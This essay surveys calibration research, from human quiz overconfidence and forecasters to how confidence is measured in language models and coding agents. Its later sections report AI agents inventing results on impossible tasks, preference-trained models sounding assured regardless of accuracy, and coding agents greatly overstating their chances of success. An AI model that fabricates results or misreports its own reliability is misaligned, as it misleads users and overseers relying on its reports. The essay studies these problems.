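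The usual explanations of overconfidence do not easily account for the effect. One is that people search their memory for reasons that support an answer and neglect reasons against it. Another is that they like to think well of themselves. Either habit should make people overconfident on easy questions too. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) question whether people would switch from searching for supporting reasons to searching for opposing ones once they answer more than 75 percent of a test correctly.

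### Who chose the questions?

In the early 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, and Peter Juslin independently, argued that the quizzes made people look overconfident. People who don't know an answer usually infer it from something they do know. Asked which of two cities is further north, they might pick the colder one. This works for most pairs of cities, such as Berlin and Rome, but quiz writers would rather ask about New York and Rome, because Rome is slightly further north and almost everyone gets it wrong.

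Suppose the colder city is further north in 90 of 100 pairs. A person who always picks the more northern city as the colder one, with a confidence of 0.9, is perfectly calibrated over the 100 pairs. If a quiz writer selects all 10 exceptions and only 20 of the other pairs, the person gets 20 of 30 right, or 67 percent, and looks badly overconfident, although their knowledge and confidence have not changed. This is an example of the reference class problem, because 0.9 is the right confidence for the full set of pairs but too high for the quiz writer's selection.

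Researchers still choose questions this way when it suits their purpose. To provoke discussion, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used 30 two-choice questions that people often got wrong. In a preliminary test, people were right 47 percent of the time and 64.3 percent confident. This 17-point gap is not a measure of how overconfident people are in daily life.

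Gigerenzer's group tested the idea with a random sample of 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They formed all 300 possible pairs and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city in each pair was larger. The students were right about 72 percent of the time, and their average confidence was close to that. On 50 ordinary quiz questions, the same students were 67 percent confident and only 53 percent right.

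Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin replied in 1992 that the city questions were easier, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They asked people to compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education. People were right on 68 percent of the population questions, 51 percent of the voting questions and 49 percent of the education questions, and their confidence was too high.

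One pair of question sets could not settle the dispute, so Juslin and colleagues collected every suitable data set they could find. They counted a set as random only if the researchers had defined a population, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn items from it by chance.

| | Selected questions (95 sets) | Random questions (35 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
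| Share correct | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Average gap, ignoring its direction | 0.10 | 0.03 |

People were equally confident on the selected and random questions, as Gigerenzer and Juslin had predicted, but got fewer of the selected ones right. The last row shows that the result for the random sets wasn't just large errors in opposite directions canceling out.

To address Griffin and Tversky's objection, Juslin and colleagues also compared hard question sets of equal difficulty, with about 65 percent correct answers in each. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 points on the random ones. This suggests that the choice of questions matters even when difficulty is the same, though random selection didn't remove overconfidence on hard questions. The comparison isn't decisive, because the data came from different studies with different participants,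 and nobody had randomly assigned the questions to them.

### Noise that looks like overconfidence

Part of the remaining gap may come from random error in the numbers people report. A person may be equally sure of two answers but write 0.8 for one and 0.9 for the other. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) starts from two bodies of research whose results seem to conflict. Estimates are usually too cautious when experimenters know the correct probability of each case and average the estimates people give for it, but usually too extreme when experimenters group cases by estimate and calculate the hit rate for each group, as in a calibration test. Random error can produce both results from the same answers.

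Suppose a woman answers 100 questions of each of three kinds and gets 60 percent of the first kind right, 75 percent of the second and 90 percent of the third. Her real credences match these rates exactly, but her reports are noisy. She writes down her real credence only 60 percent of the time, and otherwise she is equally likely to write either of the other two numbers.

| Kind of question | Says 0.60 | Says 0.75 | Says 0.90 | Average stated confidence |
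|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate 0.60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Hit rate 0.75 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate 0.90 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0.81 |
| Hit rate of answers in the column | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | |

Her credences are perfectly calibrated, but she can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how a tester groups her answers. If the tester groups them by stated confidence, reading down the columns, she gets 54 + 15 + 12 = 81 of the 100 answers she gives at 0.9 right, so she looks overconfident by 9 points. If the tester groups them by difficulty, reading along the rows, her average stated confidence is 0.81 on the questions she gets right 90 percent of the time, so she looks underconfident by 9 points on those and overconfident on the hardest questions. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect.

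The cause is regression to the mean. Her answers at 0.9 include some that she believes less strongly and has overstated by accident, but none that she has understated, because 0.9 is the highest number she uses. Asking her each question twice would help separate noise from a real bias. If her slips are independent, the answers she gives at 0.9 both times will have a hit rate of about 86 percent instead of 81. For someone who reported beliefs without noise, and whose 0.9 beliefs were true 81 percent of the time, the hit rate would stay at 81 percent.

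Noise of this kind does not fully explain the results of the classic experiments. The woman's average stated confidence over all 300 questions is 0.75, the same as her overall hit rate, whereas Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants were 10 points too confident on average. The ends of the scale account for a little of that gap, because when a person is guessing and her real credence is 0.5, an error can only raise her report. Juslin and colleagues estimate that this effect would add only two or three points of overconfidence on a test where 64 percent of answers are correct. Most of the 10 points must come from the choice of questions or from real overconfidence.

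The hard-easy effect has a further statistical cause. If a test happens to include many questions that people get wrong, the test will look hard and the people will look overconfident, because difficulty and overconfidence are both calculated from the share of correct answers. Researchers can avoid this by using one half of a test to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

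Juslin and colleagues applied this correction, and another for the ends of the scale, to 17 random sets from their own laboratory. The hard-easy effect shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant. On the corrected figures, people would be overconfident by 3 points on a test where they got half the answers right, and underconfident by 6 points on one where they got everything right. The researchers warn that each correction depends on assumptions, and that combining corrections may compound errors.

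They also set a demanding standard for real bias: it would have to appear as overconfidence at most levels of difficulty. They found no study with randomly chosen questions, more than 75 percent correct answers and significant overconfidence. This is good evidence against a habit that inflates confidence on every question. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people fail to notice how hard a question is, since that would produce overconfidence only on hard questions.

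The source of the gap between confidence and accuracy matters less to someone who has to rely on another person's stated confidence. A listener who hears the woman in the example say 0.9 should expect her to be right 81 percent of the time, even though nothing is wrong with her beliefs. That correction would be wrong for someone who answers the same questions without noise.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

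Part of the disagreement came from using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. In 2008 Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (wrongly thinking you did better than other people), and overprecision (being too sure that your beliefs are accurate).

A person can overestimate her own score and still underrate herself compared with others. Suppose everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a test that turns out to be very hard, and everyone gets 2. After taking it, one woman notices that it went badly, so she lowers the estimate of her own score to 3. She knows less about how others did, so she lowers her estimate of their scores only to 4. She has overestimated her score by one point, and she wrongly thinks she did worse than average. On an easy test where everyone gets 8, she might guess 7 for herself and 6 for others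 by the same reasoning. She then underestimates her score and wrongly thinks she did better than average.

This explains why overestimation and overplacement both depend on difficulty, in opposite directions. People can show both patterns without being vain, if they sensibly stay closer to their prior expectations when they have poor information. Driving is an everyday task that most people do well, and in one well-known survey 93 percent of American drivers rated themselves as better than the median driver.

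Overprecision is more persistent. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range instead of a single answer, such as two numbers that they are 98 percent sure the population of Brazil lies between. If people were calibrated, the truth would fall outside these ranges 2 percent of the time, but Lichtenstein and colleagues report that it does so 20 to 50 percent of the time. Juslin and colleagues accept that people are more overconfident when they give ranges than when they choose between two answers. They attribute most of the difference to random error, which affects ranges more, and a modest part to people staying too close to their first guess.

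A two-choice question with a confidence rating doesn't distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because expecting too many correct answers and being too sure of an answer are equivalent on such a question. Asking separate questions can distinguish them. After each block of 50 questions, Gigerenzer's group also asked the Konstanz students how many they thought they had got right. On the ordinary quiz, the students' confidence in single answers implied about 33 correct answers out of 50, but they estimated about 25 and got about 26 right.

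So the students knew fairly well how they had done, but were too sure of each answer. These judgments are incoherent, because a person's expected number of correct answers must equal the sum of her credences in each answer. Gigerenzer attributes this to people using different reference classes for the two judgments. A question about Rome makes them think of cities, and a question about their score makes them think of earlier quizzes. To estimate how often such a person is right, an observer would do better to ask for her expected score than to average her confidence ratings.

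To compare people and language models on all three kinds of overconfidence, Moore has since asked both to guess how others answered a survey. *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, on the Social Science Prediction Platform, collected forecasts of the result until the end of November 2026.

### Forecasters who find out

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people whose confidence can be taken at face value. The United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. Lichtenstein and colleagues plot a quarter of them, with more than 16,800 forecasts in each curve. For the period immediately after the forecast, the stated chance of rain differed from how often it rained by an average of 3 percentage points. For forecasts two periods further ahead, the average difference was still only 5 points.

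Forecasters were not always so well calibrated. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts and gave too high a chance of rain across most of the scale. They may have done this deliberately, since people complain more about getting wet than about carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the later improvement partly to years of experience with probabilities.

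Weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether they were right, but most participants in these quiz experiments were never told. Practice with feedback can improve calibration. In an experiment from 1958, 14 people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and saw their own calibration curves after each of five sessions. All but one improved, and the average calibration error fell by 48 percent. In a study by Stuart Oskamp, people looked at the personality-test profiles of hospital patients and judged whether each patient had been admitted for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. Those who got similar feedback lowered their confidence from 78 to 74 percent but became no more accurate, and were still right only 68 percent of the time.

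The Weather Bureau differs from a quiz in more than feedback. Forecasters have to give a number for every day, so nobody can pick out the days on which the usual signs are misleading. In a study published in 1975, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked 150 Israeli students about President Nixon's coming visits to China and the Soviet Union, for example whether he would meet Mao at least once. The students had no training and no expertise in foreign affairs, but their calibration curve was close to the diagonal for most of its length. Whoever wrote the questions didn't know the answers either, so they couldn't choose the ones that people would tend to get wrong.

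Forecasting tournaments share this advantage, because their questions are about elections, wars and treaties whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Moore and other researchers reported in 2017 on a three-year tournament in which thousands of people made geopolitical forecasts. The forecasters' average confidence was about 3 percentage points too high, and the excess was larger among their most confident forecasts. Forecasters who had received training and worked in teams were overconfident by only about 1 point on average. Training explains some of this good calibration, but even the untrained forecasters were much better calibrated than people usually are on a quiz.

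### Confidence borrowed from an AI

People now often form a belief after asking an AI system, and their confidence depends partly on how the system presents its answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to find out what happens when the AI's answer is wrong. They chose six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants either typed an answer or declined to answer.

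Participants in the first experiment declined 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent when they could consult the model. In a repeat of the experiment, using answers the model had already produced, the rates were 44 and 3 percent. In the second experiment, 812 participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Half of them earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

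| Condition | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6% | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 75.9% | 10% |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7% | 33% |
| AI available, money at stake | 73.5% | 17% |

The participants without AI were close to calibrated on average. Access to the model nearly doubled confidence when money was at stake and multiplied it by about two and a half when it wasn't. Across the three experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake were right 27.5 percent of the time without AI and 9.2 percent with it. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves.

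Money made people consult the model a little less and reject its answers more often, though they still rarely declined to answer. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, and the results were much the same.

These experiments also use selected questions, so they call for the same caution as the old quizzes. If the model had been right 90 percent of the time, a person who followed it with 76 percent confidence would have been underconfident. Marcoccia and colleagues chose the film questions to rule out sensible reliance on a good tool, and they say nobody has yet tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually correct. Their results show that confidence can rise steeply without any gain in accuracy, but not how overconfident people are with the AI tools they normally use. The gap between confidence and accuracy may be far smaller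 when the help is good. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, while they overestimated those scores by about 4.

An AI system can also make people less overconfident. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 people without medical training judged the chance that a white blood cell in a picture was cancerous. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's verdict after each. Finally, they judged new cells without help or feedback, for a chance at a $4 bonus that depended on their Brier score.

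The system was right about 94 percent of the time in all three groups, but the researchers displayed its verdicts differently to each. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50 percent given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore mostly close to 0 or 100 percent. The third saw only "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

Calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probability and hit rate, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 among people who saw the overly cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the other two groups. At the start, people in all three groups were right about 70 percent of the time, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent. A well-calibrated system that was nearly always right and nearly always certain gave them no examples of doubt to follow.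 The cautious system's lower certainty happened to suit people who were right much less often than it was.

They seem to have become less certain about everything without learning which cells were hard to judge. Their ability to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones improved no more than that of the other groups. Lower confidence was enough to improve their calibration, as it was for Oskamp's trainees. The test came in the same session as the training, so the improvement may not last. The same display might have worsened the calibration of a person who was already too cautious.

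## What confidence means in language models and AI agents

Most tests of people's calibration rely on the number a person reports, because nobody can directly observe how strongly that person believes something. With a language model, researchers can also read the probabilities from which it picks its words, ask it the same question a hundred times, and record its internal activity. Each method gives a number between 0 and 1 that researchers call the model's confidence, and these numbers can differ widely for the same question.

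### Four numbers for one answer

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The most direct measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. If someone asks whether the Danube flows through Belgrade, and the model gives the token "Yes" a probability of 0.75, its confidence is 0.75. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it.

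Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small models with the strongest ones on tasks in a computer terminal. Before each model starts a task, it is asked to "estimate the probability that you will complete this task successfully". The model writes its reply, perhaps 0.85, one token at a time like any other text.

A model's confidence can be estimated from how often it gives the same answer to a repeated question, which requires neither a stated number nor access to the token probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 tries, which suggests a confidence of about 95 percent. If it named Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its confidence in Fincher would be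 about 40 percent. Researchers have to count answers by meaning because, as Lin and colleagues point out, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. A model that gives each of them 50 times in 100 tries has given the same answer every time.

The remaining number comes from a classifier, usually called a probe, that researchers train on the model's internal activity. As the model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers collect these lists for many questions, note which ones the model answered correctly, and fit a weight to each entry. For a new question, the probe gives

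confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. The rest of the formula turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1. A probe of this kind can't exist without a record of which earlier answers were right, whereas anyone can compute the other three numbers for a model that nobody has ever tested.

### How the numbers come apart

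Some of the disagreement comes from settings that have nothing to do with the question. Most systems let the user choose a temperature, T, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The model first gives each token a score x, and the token's probability is then

p = e^(x/T) / Σ e^(xᵢ/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that only "Yes" and "No" have any real chance, and that "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 its probability is 0.90, and at 2 it is 0.63. Someone who counts repeated answers would therefore find 90 percent agreement at one setting and 63 percent at the other, from the same model on the same question. Another common setting restricts the draw to the few most probable tokens, and a strict enough limit makes the model give the same answer every time.

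Long answers cause a different problem. If each of 50 words has a probability of 0.8, the whole sentence has a probability of about 1 in 70,000. The model's confidence in the fact may still be very high, since most of the remaining probability could belong to other wordings of the same fact.

Stated confidence can also differ from token probability, because the model produces it by writing about its answer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared the two on the same questions, using agents built on models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better, and the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

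| Questions | Stated confidence: error, AUROC | Token probability in the last step: error, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.101, 0.699 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.424, 0.614 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.656, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |

Token probability did slightly better on the first two sets, and stated confidence did slightly better on the third. Both were badly calibrated on the harder questions, so these results give little reason to treat either one as the model's real confidence.

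### Does a model have credences?

Keeling and Street, of Google Research, ask whether any of these numbers measures a credence. They defend three claims, about what researchers mean, whether models have credences, and whether current methods can measure them.

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers write that a model is 75 percent confident, they usually mean it literally. The phrase is not usually shorthand for a token probability, they argue, because researchers attribute confidence about films and chemistry to models, and a token probability concerns only which token comes next. They add that many of these researchers care what lies behind the numbers, since they say they want honest models, which report their own uncertainty faithfully. Some also warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, which would not worry them if they only wanted useful numbers.

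The second claim is that models may plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour, rather than a summary of an agent's choices as in Savage's theorem. A brain and a computer could both have such a state if it is defined by its function. Keeling and Street do not treat models' own reports as evidence, because training teaches models to reproduce human language, including how people express certainty.

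Probes provide somewhat better evidence. Using the activity inside a model as it reads statements, they can distinguish true statements from false ones better than chance, so the activity must carry some information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that what a probe detects need not be a belief. If a model had desires about the same statements, and the desires happened to be stronger for true ones, a probe could succeed by detecting the desires. Even a belief-like state could be all or nothing, with no degrees of confidence to measure.

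Third, they claim that the usual methods might fail to measure credences even if models have them. Suppose someone asks a model whether the Danube flows through Belgrade, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "Sure" and other ways of agreeing 0.20, "Probably" 0.15, all ways of disagreeing 0.10, and irrelevant words 0.05.

| Rule for turning tokens into a credence | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
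| Add up all the ways of agreeing | 0.70 |
| Divide agreement by agreement plus disagreement | 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 |

Each rule has a flaw. The one that uses only "Yes" ignores "Sure", which means the same thing. Adding up all the ways of agreeing gives the model a confidence of 0.70 in the proposition and 0.10 in its negation, which don't sum to 1 because other words take up the remaining 0.20. Dividing the probability of agreement by the combined probability of agreement and disagreement solves that problem but ignores "Probably", which surely expresses an opinion about the Danube. Nobody knows how to combine a 0.15 probability of writing "Probably" with a 0.70 probability of agreeing outright. Rewording the question as "Is it true that the Danube flows through Belgrade?" can also change the results.

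Keeling and Street are a little more hopeful about measuring a model's confidence by how often it gives the same answer. A temperature of 1 with no limit on the choice of tokens is a natural setting because it keeps the probabilities the model learned in training. But they know of no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match a credence. Such a mechanism is needed because the two can differ. A person who is 70 percent sure that the Danube flows through Belgrade, and has to answer yes or no a hundred times, will say yes every time.

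### Replies to the sceptical argument

One of Keeling and Street's objections to stated confidence seems too strong. They argue that a model's report can't directly reveal its credence, because the model draws the report at random and could have given a different one. But people's reports vary too. The woman in the earlier example wrote down her real credence only 60 percent of the time, and that was no reason to think she had no credence. They grant that many reports together might reveal credence better than one, for people and models alike.

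People's stated confidence also depends on the wording of the question and the scale, as Kadane and Fischhoff noted. A model's sensitivity to rewording could mean that its credences are unstable rather than that it has none. A sceptic can answer that we have other grounds for attributing beliefs to people, so inconsistent reports are weaker evidence against their having beliefs.

A calibration test works on any of the four numbers, whether or not it is a credence, so much of the dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how often a model is right. It matters more to someone who relies on the number in a new situation. If a model writes 0.9 because confident people tend to write 0.9 after similar sentences, good calibration on familiar questions is weaker evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

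### Stated confidence and choices

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran an experiment close to Ramsey's idea of judging belief by action. They offered language models a series of nine contracts, each to write a short computer program. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, the model stated its chance of success. If it accepted, it gained $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

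Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly what a rational agent would choose if it believed the models' stated confidence, and they take this as support for treating the reports as sincere. But the stated confidence was too high. Even on the ninth contract, every model still rated its chance of success above 50% on average, though several, including the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, had become less overconfident.

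Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) learned to accept only about half the contracts, although its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. Alternatively, the model's credence may have fallen further than the confidence it reported. We can't tell these explanations apart from the model's choices alone, just as we can't tell from the price of a betting ticket whether the buyer doubts the proposition or values money differently when it is true.

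A model can also recognise a problem and fail to act on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as an agent, meaning that it worked through tasks in steps, using tools. They gave it 64 computer tasks that it couldn't properly complete. A task might, for example, ask it to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks but met the full standard for responding to it in only 26. To meet the standard, it had to invent no results, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. In some of the other 28 cases, it may have failed only on procedure.

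Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions and software around the model without retraining it. One search for changes rewarded only correct responses to impossible tasks. On the tasks they used to choose the changes, the share of responses that met the standard rose from 45 to 94 percent. A similar search in a simulated shop left the score on new impossible tasks at 25 percent, and the agent completed fewer possible tasks.

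### Training for text and training for approval

The initial training of a language model rewards accurate probabilities, at least about text. The model predicts the next token in a huge collection of writing, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This logarithmic score is proper, so the model does best when the probability it gives each token matches how often that token follows similar text. But that frequency can differ from the chance that a statement is true. If 80 percent of the passages that begin a certain sentence finish it with a myth, the best-scoring model gives the myth a probability of 0.8.

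A model's confidence can be read as a probability of being correct quite well on questions where the common answer is usually right. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and others, which found that sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions under suitable prompts. The same study found that further training on people's preferences can make models' reported confidence less reliable and more overconfident. If the people who rate answers prefer assured ones, the model learns to sound assured whether or not its answer is likely to be right. Grading rules that give no credit for "I don't know" have a similar effect.

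Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that even a language model perfectly calibrated to its training text must make up some facts of the kind that appear only once in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday. The share of facts that appear only once sets a lower limit on how often the model does this. A model that has seen a fact only once has little to distinguish the true version from a plausible invention.

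### Ten models that predicted their own accuracy

Developers can also train a model directly to estimate whether it will be right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested what models learn from this by training ten small models with downloadable weights, including Llama 2 from 2023 and Ministral 3 from December 2025. The models read multiple-choice questions on science, medicine or arithmetic and had to predict before answering how accurate they would be, measured as the probability they gave to the correct option.

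Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). After training, a probe fitted along with small changes to the model reached 0.73 on questions from new topics. The two figures measure confidence in different ways, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement appeared in every model and every set of questions.

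Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with the model's consistency, or how far it concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. For M options with probabilities p₁ to p_M,

consistency = 1 + (Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln M.

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one wrong answer out of four and 0.01 to each of the others, including the right one. Its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01. Repeating the question would only make the model look more reliable.

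On test questions from medical specialties absent from training, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was often highly confident when it consistently chose the same wrong answer. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the level of pure guessing, though its actual accuracy was often lower.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions, because both sets contained similar calculations at different levels of difficulty. When models trained on arithmetic answered questions in science or medicine, their confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the same shift appeared as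 questions became less like the training data.

The models seem to have learned to detect how settled they are on an answer, which they can do for any question. They also seem to have learned how often they are right on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could from their results. This second skill is of little use on unfamiliar kinds of question.

Confidence still carries information about accuracy on unfamiliar questions, since a correlation of 0.81 is high. When a model has learned a subject well, the answer it gives consistently is usually the correct one. But confidence doesn't help identify errors that the model makes every time. Its training text contains falsehoods as well as truths, and it may have learned both equally firmly, in which case nothing inside it marks the false ones. Yax and colleagues note that people may have the same limitation, citing a 2021 experiment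 by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had seen followed the consistency of their judgments more closely than the accuracy.

All ten models were small and answered without first reasoning in writing. A large model that works through a problem might catch some errors that these models repeated. Yax and colleagues propose studying larger models and reasoning tasks next.

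### From one answer to a long task

An agent that repairs a program may take dozens of steps, and its user mostly wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 95 percent chance of being right, and any wrong step makes the task fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. An agent that judges only its latest step may still report 95 percent confidence.

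Multiplying the confidence of the steps is no general solution either, because errors are seldom independent. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that depend on the same fair coin. In one version, both steps succeed if the coin lands heads. In another, the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails. Each step has a 50 percent chance of success in both versions, so an agent that gives every step 0.5 is perfectly calibrated about steps, and the product is always 0.25. But the chance of completing both steps is 0.5 in the first version and 0 in the second. For any two steps,

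P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if success at one step makes success at the other more likely. With 20 steps at 95 percent each, the chance of finishing could be anything from 0 to 95 percent, depending on how the errors go together. Real agents complicate this further, since they can sometimes notice a mistake and repair it.

Zhang and colleagues describe how an early error can leave an agent confident and wrong. If the agent picks the wrong tool or misreads the request at the start, every later step may follow sensibly from that mistake. Its confidence in the last few steps is then high, and averaging confidence over the whole run can hide a single low-confidence step near the beginning.

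### Coding agents that forecast their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested how well agents predict success on such tasks. It used the then-new models GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Each task required changes to a real software project, on average 107 lines in about four files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but couldn't run code.

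| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were heavily overconfident. Gemini was the worst, with a gap of 55 points between its confidence and its success rate. Its predictions before starting work averaged 99 percent, which left almost no room to separate hard tasks from easy ones.

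Surprisingly, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished work. In one case a model estimated a 45 percent chance of success beforehand, because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible solution, it gave 82 percent, but the solution failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that finished code draws attention to how reasonable it looks and away from how hard the task was. None of the differences is statistically significant. The earlier estimates did better for all three models, but if each result were a fair coin flip, that would happen one time in eight. The three results also come from the same 100 tasks, so they aren't independent.

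Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, lowering the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's confidence fell by about 11 points on successful work and 12 on failed work, so the request lowered its confidence without making it better at telling the two apart. Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures. A good reviewer would show this pattern, but with so few tasks it could be due to chance.

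Agreement between the models did not mean they were right. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87 percent of tasks, but the shared prediction was correct in only 13 percent of those cases. All three tended to predict success, so their agreement mostly reflected a common bias.

These success rates are for models from around the end of 2025, and coding agents have become much more capable since. More capable agents can look better calibrated without being any better at telling which of their attempts succeed. If Gemini had kept predicting 77 percent and its success rate had risen to 77 percent, its overconfidence would have disappeared, but its predictions would still have been no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

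### Confidence during the work

In a study reported in December 2025, Barkan and colleagues gave 499 programming tasks to each of ten OpenAI and Anthropic models released between 2024 and late 2025. After each tool use, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. The researchers expected agents to judge their chances better as a task went on.

Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Its confidence rose quickly on tasks it would solve, but also rose slowly on tasks it would fail. In the early steps, the Sonnet models' confidence therefore became better at distinguishing the two, but it later became worse than it had been at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

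Kaddour and colleagues found nearly the opposite trend. When a second copy of the model reviewed the work at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, its confidence usually fell. For Claude Opus 4.5, average confidence dropped from 58 to 17 percent, below the true success rate of 27 percent. These drops did little to distinguish failures from successes, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded.

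The two experiments used different tasks and mostly different models. Barkan and colleagues also questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an observer. An agent may take each completed step as progress, whereas an observer sees a job that is still unfinished. Neither explanation has been tested directly. In both experiments, the change in a model's confidence during a task was often a poor guide to the result.

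### Search tools and code tools

The tools an agent uses can also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of web search and running code on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The model answered questions without tools, then with instructions to use a tool, and then after training to use it. The table shows its average confidence in its answers to the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

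| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ) | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Varied maths (MATH-500) | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident in them when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something that seems to support the model's answer, even if it is irrelevant or wrong. A program that crashes or prints an impossible number gives the model a definite reason to doubt its answer.

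Search raised the model's accuracy on the general knowledge questions from 15.5 to 43.1 percent, so some increase in confidence was reasonable. But a model that is still wrong more than half the time shouldn't be about 95 percent confident in its wrong answers. Code didn't produce good calibration either, since the model remained at least 87 percent confident in wrong answers to maths questions.

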